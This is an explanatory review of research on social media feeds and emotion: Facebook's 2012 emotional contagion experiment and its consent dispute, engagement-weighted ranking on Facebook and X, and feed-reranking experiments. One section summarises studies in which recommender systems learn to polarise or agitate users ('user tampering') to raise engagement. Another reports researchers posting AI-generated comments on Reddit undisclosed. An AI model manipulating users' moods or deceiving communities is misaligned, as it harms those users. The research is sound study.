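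To compare word counts with feelings directly, Panger then asked 344 Facebook users several times a day for a week how they felt, and collected their status updates from the same period. The balance of positive and negative words counted by LIWC had a correlation of 0.09 with how positive people felt, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.07 for happiness and 0.01 for sadness. People's own ratings of their posts matched their feelings more closely. The Psychologist describes a similar result for everyday speech, in which the number of emotional words people used did not track their mood.

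A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Kross and colleagues also found no link between the words in people's Facebook posts and the feelings they reported. When they simulated having more observations, the relationships became statistically significant, but in three of the six models they went in the wrong direction.

If people's words reflect their feelings only weakly, a small change in words could also accompany a large change in feelings. If the altered feeds changed words only by changing feelings, and the correlation between the two is 0.09, a shift of 0.02 SD in words would require a shift of about 0.2 SD in feelings. That is not far below the average benefit of psychological interventions and seems implausibly large for a week of missing posts. Most of the change in words probably had another cause, but the experiment alone can't rule out either a substantial change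 in feelings or none at all.

### Matching the tone of the feed

Panger argues that mimicry and conformity would produce the same results as emotional contagion. People may adjust their tone to suit the posts around them, or pick up their friends' vocabulary. They can also copy a friend's text, but only if they see the post.

Kramer and colleagues argued that mimicry could not fully explain the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words even though no positive posts had been added to their feeds. They also argued that if users were reacting to friends' news rather than friends' emotions, bad news should have had more influence than good news. The effects of reducing positive and negative posts did not differ significantly in size.

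The comparison of good and bad news is misleading because, at any given withholding probability, the group missing positive posts lost about twice as many posts as the group missing negative posts. Each withheld negative post therefore had about twice the effect, in standard deviations, of each withheld positive post. By the paper's reasoning, this would support the explanation that users were reacting to news.

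The increase in words of the opposite emotion is harder to interpret. In a 2016 journal article, Panger pointed out that removing positive posts can raise the share of negative posts in the feed. If Facebook withheld half of someone's positive posts, and no post contained both kinds of words, negative posts would rise from 22.4% to 29.2% of the feed. Some users could then write more negative words by copying what had become more common.

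But some posts contain both kinds of words, and withholding them removes negative words along with positive ones. Kramer told Panger that he did not know how many there were. If 10.5% of all posts contained both, the share of negative posts would not change. Panger thought the true figure was unlikely to be exactly that. However, 10.5% is plausible because it is the overlap that would occur if positive and negative words appeared in posts independently of each other. It is unclear whether this objection holds without knowing the actual overlap.

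Panger's other concern was that the experiment could not show whether friends' cheerful posts made people envious or lonely, which was what Facebook most wanted to know. People who felt that way would be unlikely to tell the same friends. In BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Issues New Experiment Guidelines, But It's Still Lousy Science*, he added that people tend to post when they are excited or angry, and less when they are sad or lonely. Some people respond to envy by posting something flattering about themselves, which would register as happiness. Schroepfer nevertheless repeated in October 2014 that people "respond positively to positive posts from their friends." The experiment supports that claim about what people write, but it provides little evidence about how they feel.

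Panger's own surveys offer limited evidence against strong contagion. Facebook posts were more positive and energetic than daily life, but people browsing Facebook felt slightly less positive than at other times and clearly less active. But Panger did not change what anyone saw, and people may open Facebook because they are already tired or bored. Emotional posts could still make them feel better or worse than other posts would have.

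### Friends of the people in the experiment

The altered feeds may also have affected people outside the experiment, since participants' friends saw what they wrote. With well over half a billion people on Facebook, someone with 200 friends would have had fewer than one friend in the experiment on average. The control groups were therefore mostly free of this influence, but the experiment also missed nearly all the spillover.

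Coviello and colleagues used rainfall to estimate that friends' responses made the total effect on posts 2.5 times the direct effect. If the same multiplier applied here, an effect of 0.02 SD would become 0.05 SD. That would still be a small effect, and only on the words people posted.

The experiment itself suggests a much smaller multiplier. If Facebook withheld half of the relevant posts from the average treated user (Kramer and colleagues did not publish the actual average), positive posts would have fallen from 46.8% to 30.5% of the feed, a drop of about 35%. Users' own positive words fell by about 2%, so users would have taken on about 6% of the change around them, giving a *c* of 0.06. The same calculation for negative posts gives about 0.09. These values would add only 6% to 10% to the direct effect, compared with the 150% that Coviello and colleagues estimated.

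The two estimates may differ because friends influence one another outside the feed and users could still see withheld posts elsewhere. Rain may also affect distant friends by means other than posts, which would make the rainfall estimate too high. Either way, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that emotional expression spreads from feed to feed without weakening.

### The consent dispute

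In most research on people, scientists tell participants what a study involves and let them refuse, but Facebook did neither. Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they joined.

*In re*, a case file from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, compares two versions of Facebook's policy. The version in force during the experiment did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added all three in May 2012, four months afterward. Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, reports the company's reply that its policy had covered the experiment with or without the word "research".

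Even with an explicit clause, users would have understood little about what was happening to them. *Beyond the EULA* (2017) points out that most users did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds. Someone who noticed a missing post might have thought a friend was hiding it.

Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment either. The university said that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on people because Facebook had run the experiment independently and he had seen only the results. According to The Cornell Daily Sun (2014), a spokesman said that Hancock and Guillory had taken part in initial discussions and in analyzing the results. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

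This cast doubt on Cornell's description of its role, but not necessarily on its decision. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, told VentureBeat's *Cornell University* (2014) that helping to design a study is part of the research. But she agreed that federal guidance did not require Cornell to review the study. Federal research rules did not bind Facebook because it was a private company, so neither collaborator had to submit the experiment to an independent ethics board.

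In July 2014, PNAS published an expression of concern, a formal notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish the paper, given what the authors had told the journal, but also wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

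*The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), the Laboratorium's list of documents on the case, shows how far the dispute spread. A US senator wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, wrote to the journal, federal regulators and Facebook. Data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain said they would look into the experiment.

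EPIC filed its own complaint with the FTC, accusing Facebook of deceiving its users and violating an order about how it described its data sharing. The FTC issued that order in July 2012, six months after the experiment, so the second accusation depends on what Facebook did with the data later.

Others thought the reaction was excessive. In a statement published in *Nature*, Meyer and 32 other ethicists called the experiment controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law." They objected to letting companies study users for profit while punishing them for publishing what they learned. Yarkoni similarly argued that Facebook's feed had always been the product of the company's choices, and that companies constantly ran experiments on users to increase revenue. He expected the backlash to make companies more secretive without making them experiment less. Later that July, Christian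 Rudder of the dating site OkCupid published a post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, describing tests that included misleading users about their compatibility.

The defenders were right that the average effect was tiny and that Facebook had only withheld posts, not written distressing ones. But nobody could be sure of the effect's size in advance, and the only eligibility rule in the paper, using Facebook in English, would not have excluded teenagers or people with depression. Because companies routinely run such tests, the other tests also deserve a closer look. Telling users in advance might have changed how they behaved, but Facebook could have told them afterward without affecting the results.

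### Research after 2014

Schroepfer announced new rules in October 2014. He said Facebook should have considered methods other than an experiment, had more senior people review the plan, and explained the research better. Studies of particular groups or of deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, would need further review before they began. Facebook set up an internal review panel that included researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and added research ethics to the training of new engineers.

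None of these changes required Facebook to ask users for consent. Fox News' *Facebook tightens research guidelines* noted there would be no external review. In a 2014 commentary, Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, asked whether the lawyers and policy staff on the panel had any training in research ethics, and whether researchers could appeal if the panel rejected a project arbitrarily. Two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, later described the review process in a law journal. Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* called this the first public disclosure of the process.

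Some researchers looked for ways to study contagion without secretly changing anyone's feed. Ferrara and Yang presented their observational study of Twitter, *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), as one that avoided such ethical problems. Others now run experiments without the platform's cooperation by recruiting volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders their feeds.

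Disputes over consent have continued, however. *Outer Limits* (2026) cites a complaint by the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, that researchers had posted AI-generated comments there without telling the community. The researchers didn't need Reddit's help to do this, so a platform's internal review panel could not have stopped them.

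## How ranking for engagement selects emotional content and can steer mood

For its 2012 experiment, Facebook withheld posts because of their emotional words. An ordinary feed can change how much emotion people see without such a rule. If users respond more to posts that anger them, a system that ranks by expected response will show more of those posts. If some moods make people scroll for longer, a feed could also increase engagement by changing users' moods. Researchers have good evidence that at least one major platform's ranking has favored angry posts, but the idea that a feed might put people in a mood because it keeps them scrolling is still mostly theoretical.

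### How a feed scores posts

Platforms want people to keep using them and seeing advertisements. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, points out, this goal is too general to settle which post to show to which user. Ranking algorithms instead use predictions about single posts. For each action a user might take, such as liking or replying, a model estimates the probability *p* that this user will take it. The ranking algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

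score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in August 2026, counts about 60 such predictions per post. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them and shows the user 35. Some weights are negative, including those for muting the author and reporting the post.

Suppose a user follows a friend and a politician. The friend posts a holiday photo, which the user has a 20% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. The politician posts something infuriating, which the user has a 2% chance of liking and a 3% chance of replying to angrily. The table shows each post's score based only on likes and replies, using the weights Social Media Today listed for Twitter's 2023 code and those JOPR gives for 2026.

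| Weights | Holiday photo | Infuriating post |
|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.205 | 0.050 |
| Twitter in 2023: like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.168 | 0.415 |
| X in August 2026: like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.125 | 0.160 |

The user is ten times as likely to like the photo, but the infuriating post ranks higher under both of the platform's formulas. With these probabilities, it ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than 7.2 times as much as a like. The formulas don't take anger into account and count a grateful reply the same as an insulting one, so a heavy weight on replies favors any post that people reply to, including posts they detest.

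A platform may give a rare action a large weight even if it doesn't especially value that action. People reply much less often than they like, so predicted replies would barely affect the score without a larger weight. According to JOPR, this is one reason given in X's code for the differences between weights. Predicted negative reactions can also reverse the ranking. In August 2026 the weight on a user marking a post "not interested" was −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows the code's releases. If the infuriating post were 0.1 percentage points more likely to get that response, its score would fall by 0.043, putting it below the photo.

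Published weights therefore can't show how often infuriating posts rank highly on a real feed. That also depends on the predictions, which come from models trained on users' past behavior. In a commentary on Twitter's 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that these data matter much more than the code. Researchers have to look at the posts people receive to find out what a feed selects.

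### Facebook's angry reaction

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the "like" button, including "love", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, its ranking algorithm counted each of these reactions as worth five likes. The company reasoned that a reaction took slightly more effort than a like and showed that a post had made an emotional impression. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported this in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, an October 2021 Washington Post article based on internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen.

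Some Facebook employees warned early on that this could favor posts that made people angry. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language and low-quality news. By then, Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction to that of four likes. In 2020 it cut the weight of all emoji reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

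After the last change, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. For this one signal, that counts against the view that platforms depend on anger for their revenue. But angry reactions were always rare. According to one 2020 document, users left 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the points from these three sources. They strongly affected the ranking of the posts that attracted them but had little effect on the feed as a whole. Angry users could also still comment, and Facebook gave long comments far more weight than any emoji.

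The documents record what employees found in Facebook's own tests, so outsiders can't check the methods. They also describe the posts and how people used the site, but not how those people felt.

### Anger in Twitter's ranked feed

Before 2023, most outside research compared popular posts with unpopular ones. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing better than emotional language did. But such comparisons can't separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices, because someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts however the feed is ordered.

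Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds for each participant in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in a single shuffled list and rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

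The algorithm's tweets were angrier, and they made readers angrier. The table shows the differences from the chronological tweets.

| Emotion | Expressed in the tweets (SD) | Felt by readers (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Anger, political tweets only | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. Readers also felt 0.12 standard deviations happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, so the ranking selected for stronger feeling in general, though most strongly for anger. Separate ratings by the language model GPT-4 of the emotions the tweets expressed were broadly similar.

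The 0.27 SD for readers' anger equals the average benefit of psychological interventions quoted earlier, but the two figures measure different things. Milli and colleagues divided the difference between the feeds by the spread of ratings in the chronological timeline, and those ratings describe momentary reactions to particular tweets. An intervention trial measures how people have felt over days or weeks. Milli and colleagues also deliberately shuffled tweets from both feeds into one list, which hides any lasting change because a reader still annoyed by one tweet carried that annoyance into tweets from both feeds. The audit is strong evidence that Twitter's ranking picked tweets that angered people more as they read them, but it doesn't show that they were angrier that evening.

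Participants had to consider every tweet, whereas people scrolling a feed skip many. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. And the algorithm influences even the chronological feed, because people learn to write what the algorithm rewards and follow accounts it has shown them. If so, the audit underestimates the algorithm's total effect on how angry Twitter was.

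Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the chronological tweets (0.06 SD), but they liked its political choices less (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so at least for political tweets, the ranking that increased time spent went against users' stated preferences.

The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed and more happiness, and readers' own emotions shifted in the same direction. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing people fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility toward their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed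 became much less hostile without shutting out opponents. Both versions drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might do considerably better.

### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the kinds of engagement an algorithm learns from can explain why it shows people unwelcome posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party, let a browser extension collect their feeds. They also completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model trained on human judgments labeled the values each post expressed.

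People followed accounts that matched their values reasonably well. The rank correlation between a person's values and those in the posts of followed accounts averaged 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order of priorities. For the values that the algorithm amplified among those posts, the correlation was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to pick out the posts that fitted people's values least. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04), so the overall finding may apply only to Democrats.

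Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Supporters of both parties liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but their replies were close to neutral, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Although replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a predicted like in the 2023 code. If Democrats reply to argue with posts they object to, and the algorithm treats those replies as a sign of interest, it will show them more such posts.

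The explanation is plausible but thinly supported. The data on individual behavior cover 961 interactions by 149 people over a single day, and the 6.8% that were replies would number only about 65. X also had many posts expressing Republican values and much engagement with them, which could produce the partisan difference without any loop. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test at a larger scale. They also measured values rather than feelings, and whether a post conflicts with someone's values doesn't determine whether it upsets them.

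Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the loop in a response included in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies, but wrote that "this is no longer true." He said the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts meant to provoke anger), and that X had known people who replied angrily were shown more of it. In July, the company therefore gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

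Bier gave no data to support his claim about the fix, so his admission about the cause is more useful. The change in the published code is also smaller than he described. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which multiplies the weight by four, not 15. Bier had called the change "a small tweak" when he announced it on July 13, as quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

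The change could still affect which post ranks first. In the earlier example, if the user and the friend follow each other, the holiday photo's score rises from 0.125 to 0.200, above the infuriating post's 0.160. But the infuriating post's score stays the same, so it would return to the top on a day when no friend posts anything.

Mick reports that by December 2026 X was labeling posts that appear to fish for replies, and that its code describes the label as removing predicted replies from such a post's score. One switch is missing from the public code, so he couldn't confirm that the rule was in force. Even if it is, it doesn't cover posts that infuriate people without openly pushing for replies.

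### Selecting posts and changing users

The ranking algorithms described so far treat the user as fixed. They predict what someone will do with each post and choose posts on that basis. If a post makes the person angry, the anger is a side effect and doesn't raise the score afterward. A system that counts later behavior can score higher by making people angry, if anger makes them engage more.

Suppose a feed shows one post per visit to a user who starts out calm. When calm, the user spends 5 minutes on a neutral post and 4 minutes on a provoking one, but the provoking post leaves them still agitated at the next visit. When agitated, they spend 8 minutes on a provoking post.

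| First visit | Second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 5 minutes | Neutral, 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Neutral, 5 minutes | Provoking, 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Provoking, 4 minutes | Provoking, 8 minutes | 12 minutes |

A system that maximizes time on the current visit shows the neutral post, because 5 minutes is more than 4. The user stays calm, so the system makes the same choice next time. A system that maximizes total time across both visits starts with the provoking post, giving up a minute now to gain three later. The two systems have the same posts, user and measure of success, and differ only in how many visits they count.

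Whether provoking users increases the total time they spend depends on how often agitation lasts until the next visit and how many users it drives away. If the system shows a neutral post whenever the agitation has worn off, provocation increases total time when the chance that agitation lasts is above one in three. Moods often fade within hours, so this favors provocation most on platforms that people open many times a day. Agitated users may also leave. If calm users always return, provocation reduces total time once agitation drives away more than a quarter of users. At a quarter, the expected total is 4 minutes plus three quarters of 8, or 10 minutes, the same as without provocation. Optimizing over a longer period can therefore make a system provoke users less as well as more.

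The example also assumes that agitated people spend longer on provoking posts, which is an empirical question. The link between worry and later news use after the Boston Marathon bombing is consistent with this assumption but doesn't prove it. The arithmetic isn't specific to anger, so if contentment made people scroll for longer, the same system would favor posts that make them content.

### Systems that alter their own users

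Researchers in machine learning have studied this possibility mainly in *reinforcement learning*, where a system tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. A feed trained this way on a user's total engagement would face the same choice as the two-visit system. No one would have to program in a concept of agitation, because the system would only need to learn that certain posts come before longer visits.

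David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in 2020 that such behavior can arise even when engineers try to prevent it by training a system only on immediate reward. Their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studies systems that change the data they will later receive, as a feed does when it changes its users. They built a simple game in which one action reduces the current reward but raises the reward available at the next step. A system that maximizes only immediate reward should never choose that action. The researchers trained several copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst performers with versions of the best. Copies that happened to take the action were performing better by the time they were compared, so they survived and spread, and the selection favored later reward even though each copy was trained only on immediate reward.

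In the same paper, a simulated recommender with this outer competition became accurate faster, but it also caused larger changes in its users' interests and in which users stayed. The authors proposed periodically moving each copy to a different group of users, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. In their tests, this could remove the effect.

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the behavior *user tampering*. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first released in 2021, they simulated users who could become politically polarized by what they read and would then click more reliably on posts for their own side. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations and exploit their more reliable clicks with its later ones. Evans and Kasirzadeh concluded that a learning system will have this option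 as long as its success depends on observable engagement.

In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a more practical proposal in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of past behavior to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalized the recommender when the predicted change departed from the change expected under a baseline that the designers consider safe, such as showing posts at random. With simulated users, the penalty prevented most of the manipulation and still allowed a good deal of engagement. Choosing the baseline is difficult because people's tastes and moods change anyway, and somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable.

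All three papers rely on simulations, which is their main weakness as evidence about real feeds. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated users became profitable when polarized because the researchers programmed them to. The simulations show that a system will find such a strategy if it exists and the training rewards it, but they can't establish whether real people become more profitable when agitated. Whether a feed can change people lastingly at all is a separate question, which has to be tested by randomizing changes to feeds.

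### How far ahead platforms look

A second objection is that many feeds in use don't plan ahead. The predictions that JOPR lists for X concern what a user will do with one post or its author, such as whether they will like the post or how many seconds they will look at it. X's model also scores each candidate independently of the others. A formula like this resembles the system that maximizes the current visit, so nothing in the formula itself favors losing a minute today to gain three tomorrow.

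Some deployed systems optimize for longer-term behavior. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with hundreds of millions of users, uses reinforcement learning to shorten the time before people come back. Its engineers described the method in 2023 in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, and reported that it increased both the number of users who returned and the number active each day. An objective like this would reward changing a user's state between visits. The study didn't measure mood, so it doesn't show whether the system does this.

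More important, a platform's engineers optimize the weights as well as the formula. Milli and colleagues write that platforms compare ranking algorithms in A/B tests, which are randomized experiments on users, to find those that keep people coming back. According to Mick's list, X changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. The first two increases were each exactly 10%, which suggests that engineers chose them by hand.

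Krueger and colleagues warned about systems that score posts by short-term results but are themselves chosen for how well they retain users. Suppose X tries two sets of ranking weights on separate groups of users for a month. If one set makes users agitated, and agitated users return more often, the company adopts that set without anyone having thought about agitation. Reassigning users every day would mostly hide this advantage, but it would also hide slow effects that platforms have good reasons to measure, such as people getting tired of clickbait and leaving.

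This argument shows that a platform could come to steer mood without intending to, but not that any platform has. The known results of such tests are mixed. When Facebook removed the angry reaction, activity did not fall. In its 2012 experiment, people wrote less when Facebook withheld positive posts, which would be a reason to keep feeds cheerful. Milli and colleagues knew that Twitter tested for retention and predicted that its algorithm would leave readers happier and less angry, but it left them both happier and angrier.

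Platforms have also begun to use signals other than engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies now predict how users would answer short surveys about posts, such as whether a post interests them, and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. X's code reserves position 12 in the feed for a survey. But engagement still dominates because users answer surveys far less often than they click. Asking whether a post is interesting also doesn't measure how it made users feel.

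### What a platform can detect

An outer competition can select only for differences that its tests can detect, which depends on the number of users in them. Take an experiment with two groups of *n* people. The difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) SDs. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time (80% power), the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So *d* must be at least 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and the number of people needed in each group is

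n ≈ 15.7/d²

| Effect (SD) | People needed per group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 215 | Average benefit of psychological interventions |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | Worsening of mental health in the pandemic's first weeks |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | Main effects on words in Facebook's 2012 experiment |
| 0.001 | 16 million | The smallest effect published for that experiment, probably in error |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. With 1,000 people in each group, an outside research team can reliably detect effects only down to about 0.13 SD. A platform with a billion users can test for an effect of 0.001 SD by enrolling about 3% of them. It needs fewer if it can adjust for how people behaved before the test. If past use has a correlation of 0.7 with present use, this adjustment roughly halves the number required.

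These figures assume that the platform has a measurement for every person. It records everyone's clicks and minutes automatically, but it has to ask people about their mood. If 1% of users answer an in-feed survey, detecting a shift of 0.02 SD in mood takes about 3.9 million people per group, and the people who answer may not be typical. Detecting a shift of 0.001 SD would take 1.6 billion per group, which is beyond even the largest platforms. Companies can therefore detect, and select for, changes in time spent far smaller than any change in mood they could measure. If a new set of weights increased time spent in a test partly by making users slightly more agitated, the company would see the extra minutes but probably not the agitation.

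## Experiments that change the feed or take the platform away

Outside researchers can use browser extensions to rearrange volunteers' feeds without the platform's help, or pay people to stay off a platform for several weeks. Unlike Facebook's 2012 experiment, many of these studies asked participants how they felt. They have found clear effects on anger and sadness while people scroll, but only very small effects on how people feel over several weeks.

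### Moving hostile political posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. All participants identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds concerned politics or social issues. *Science* published a later version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

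A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. They made up about 11% of participants' feeds at the start.

After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, so the treated group saw 23% more.

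People answered short surveys in the feed about how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, or how warmly they felt toward the other party. The table gives the effects reported in the 2024 version on 100-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |
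| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Neither treatment significantly changed how calm or excited people felt. The paper doesn't convert its effects into standard deviations, but if people's answers had an SD of 20 to 30 points, a five-point change in anger would be 0.17 to 0.25 SD. That is close to the 0.27 SD difference in readers' anger that Milli and colleagues found between ranked and chronological tweets in their audit of Twitter.

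The two treatments changed anger by almost the same amount, although one removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the other added about four. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile.

The placement of the surveys probably explains this. When the extension added a hostile post, it put the survey in the next available position, while the control group got the survey without the extra post. When it moved hostile posts down, the survey appeared where one of them had been, while the control group had just scrolled past that post. So both comparisons largely compare people who have just seen a hostile post with people who haven't. The results are strong evidence that such posts make people angrier and sadder at the time, but weak evidence about their mood for the rest of the day.

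The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. The question, included in data released with the published paper, asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media during the past week, so it didn't measure how they felt the rest of the time. With 727 people in two groups, the survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for earlier answers, so it would have missed a change of a few hundredths of an SD.

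Feelings toward the other party still differed by about two points after the experiment. These feelings are part of *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and the opposing one. Piccardi and colleagues equate the change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, but they didn't test whether it lasted more than a day.

Participants' expectations probably don't explain these results. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

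The evidence is less clear on whether a calmer feed would reduce engagement on X. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. If so, a company that chose its algorithm by engagement would have a small reason to keep the hostile posts.

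### Five new algorithms on three platforms

Seven days may be too short for a changed feed to affect people's general mood. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 American users. The study ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, though the final survey came only three to four months after the new rankings began.

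Researchers proposed three of the algorithms in a competition, and the organizers chose the other two. The table gives each algorithm's effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level. A negative number means less polarization, worse experiences or lower well-being.

| What the algorithm did | Affective polarization | Experiences on the platforms | Well-being |
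|---|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Replaced some political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Added news from reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
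| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Participants rated their well-being by reporting how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives over the previous two weeks. The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.03 SD, so these changes to the feed had almost no effect on average well-being.

But the extension could change only a small part of what people read, because it worked on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Before the changes began, recorded use averaged about 11 minutes a day on Facebook, 6 on X and 5 on Reddit. Even someone with average use of all three would have spent only 22 minutes a day on feeds the researchers could alter. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. If effects grew in proportion to time, changing all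 90 minutes could shift well-being by up to about 0.16 SD without contradicting this result.

Many participants also dropped out. About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 completed the final survey. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create a false difference between them. But the results describe people willing to keep such an extension, and the smaller sample makes the estimates less precise.

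The researchers also asked people in the feed whether reading the platform that day had made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". They found no effect, but with only about 2,300 answers, the margin of error was too wide to detect even a change as large as the one in anger on X. The two experiments therefore don't conflict.

The fall in polarization is less certain than the lack of change in well-being. If the algorithms had no effect, a result this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and polarization was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test. The 1.5-point fall in the gap on the 100-point scale was not significant at the 5% level on its own. But all five estimates are in the same direction, and the result agrees with the earlier experiment on X.

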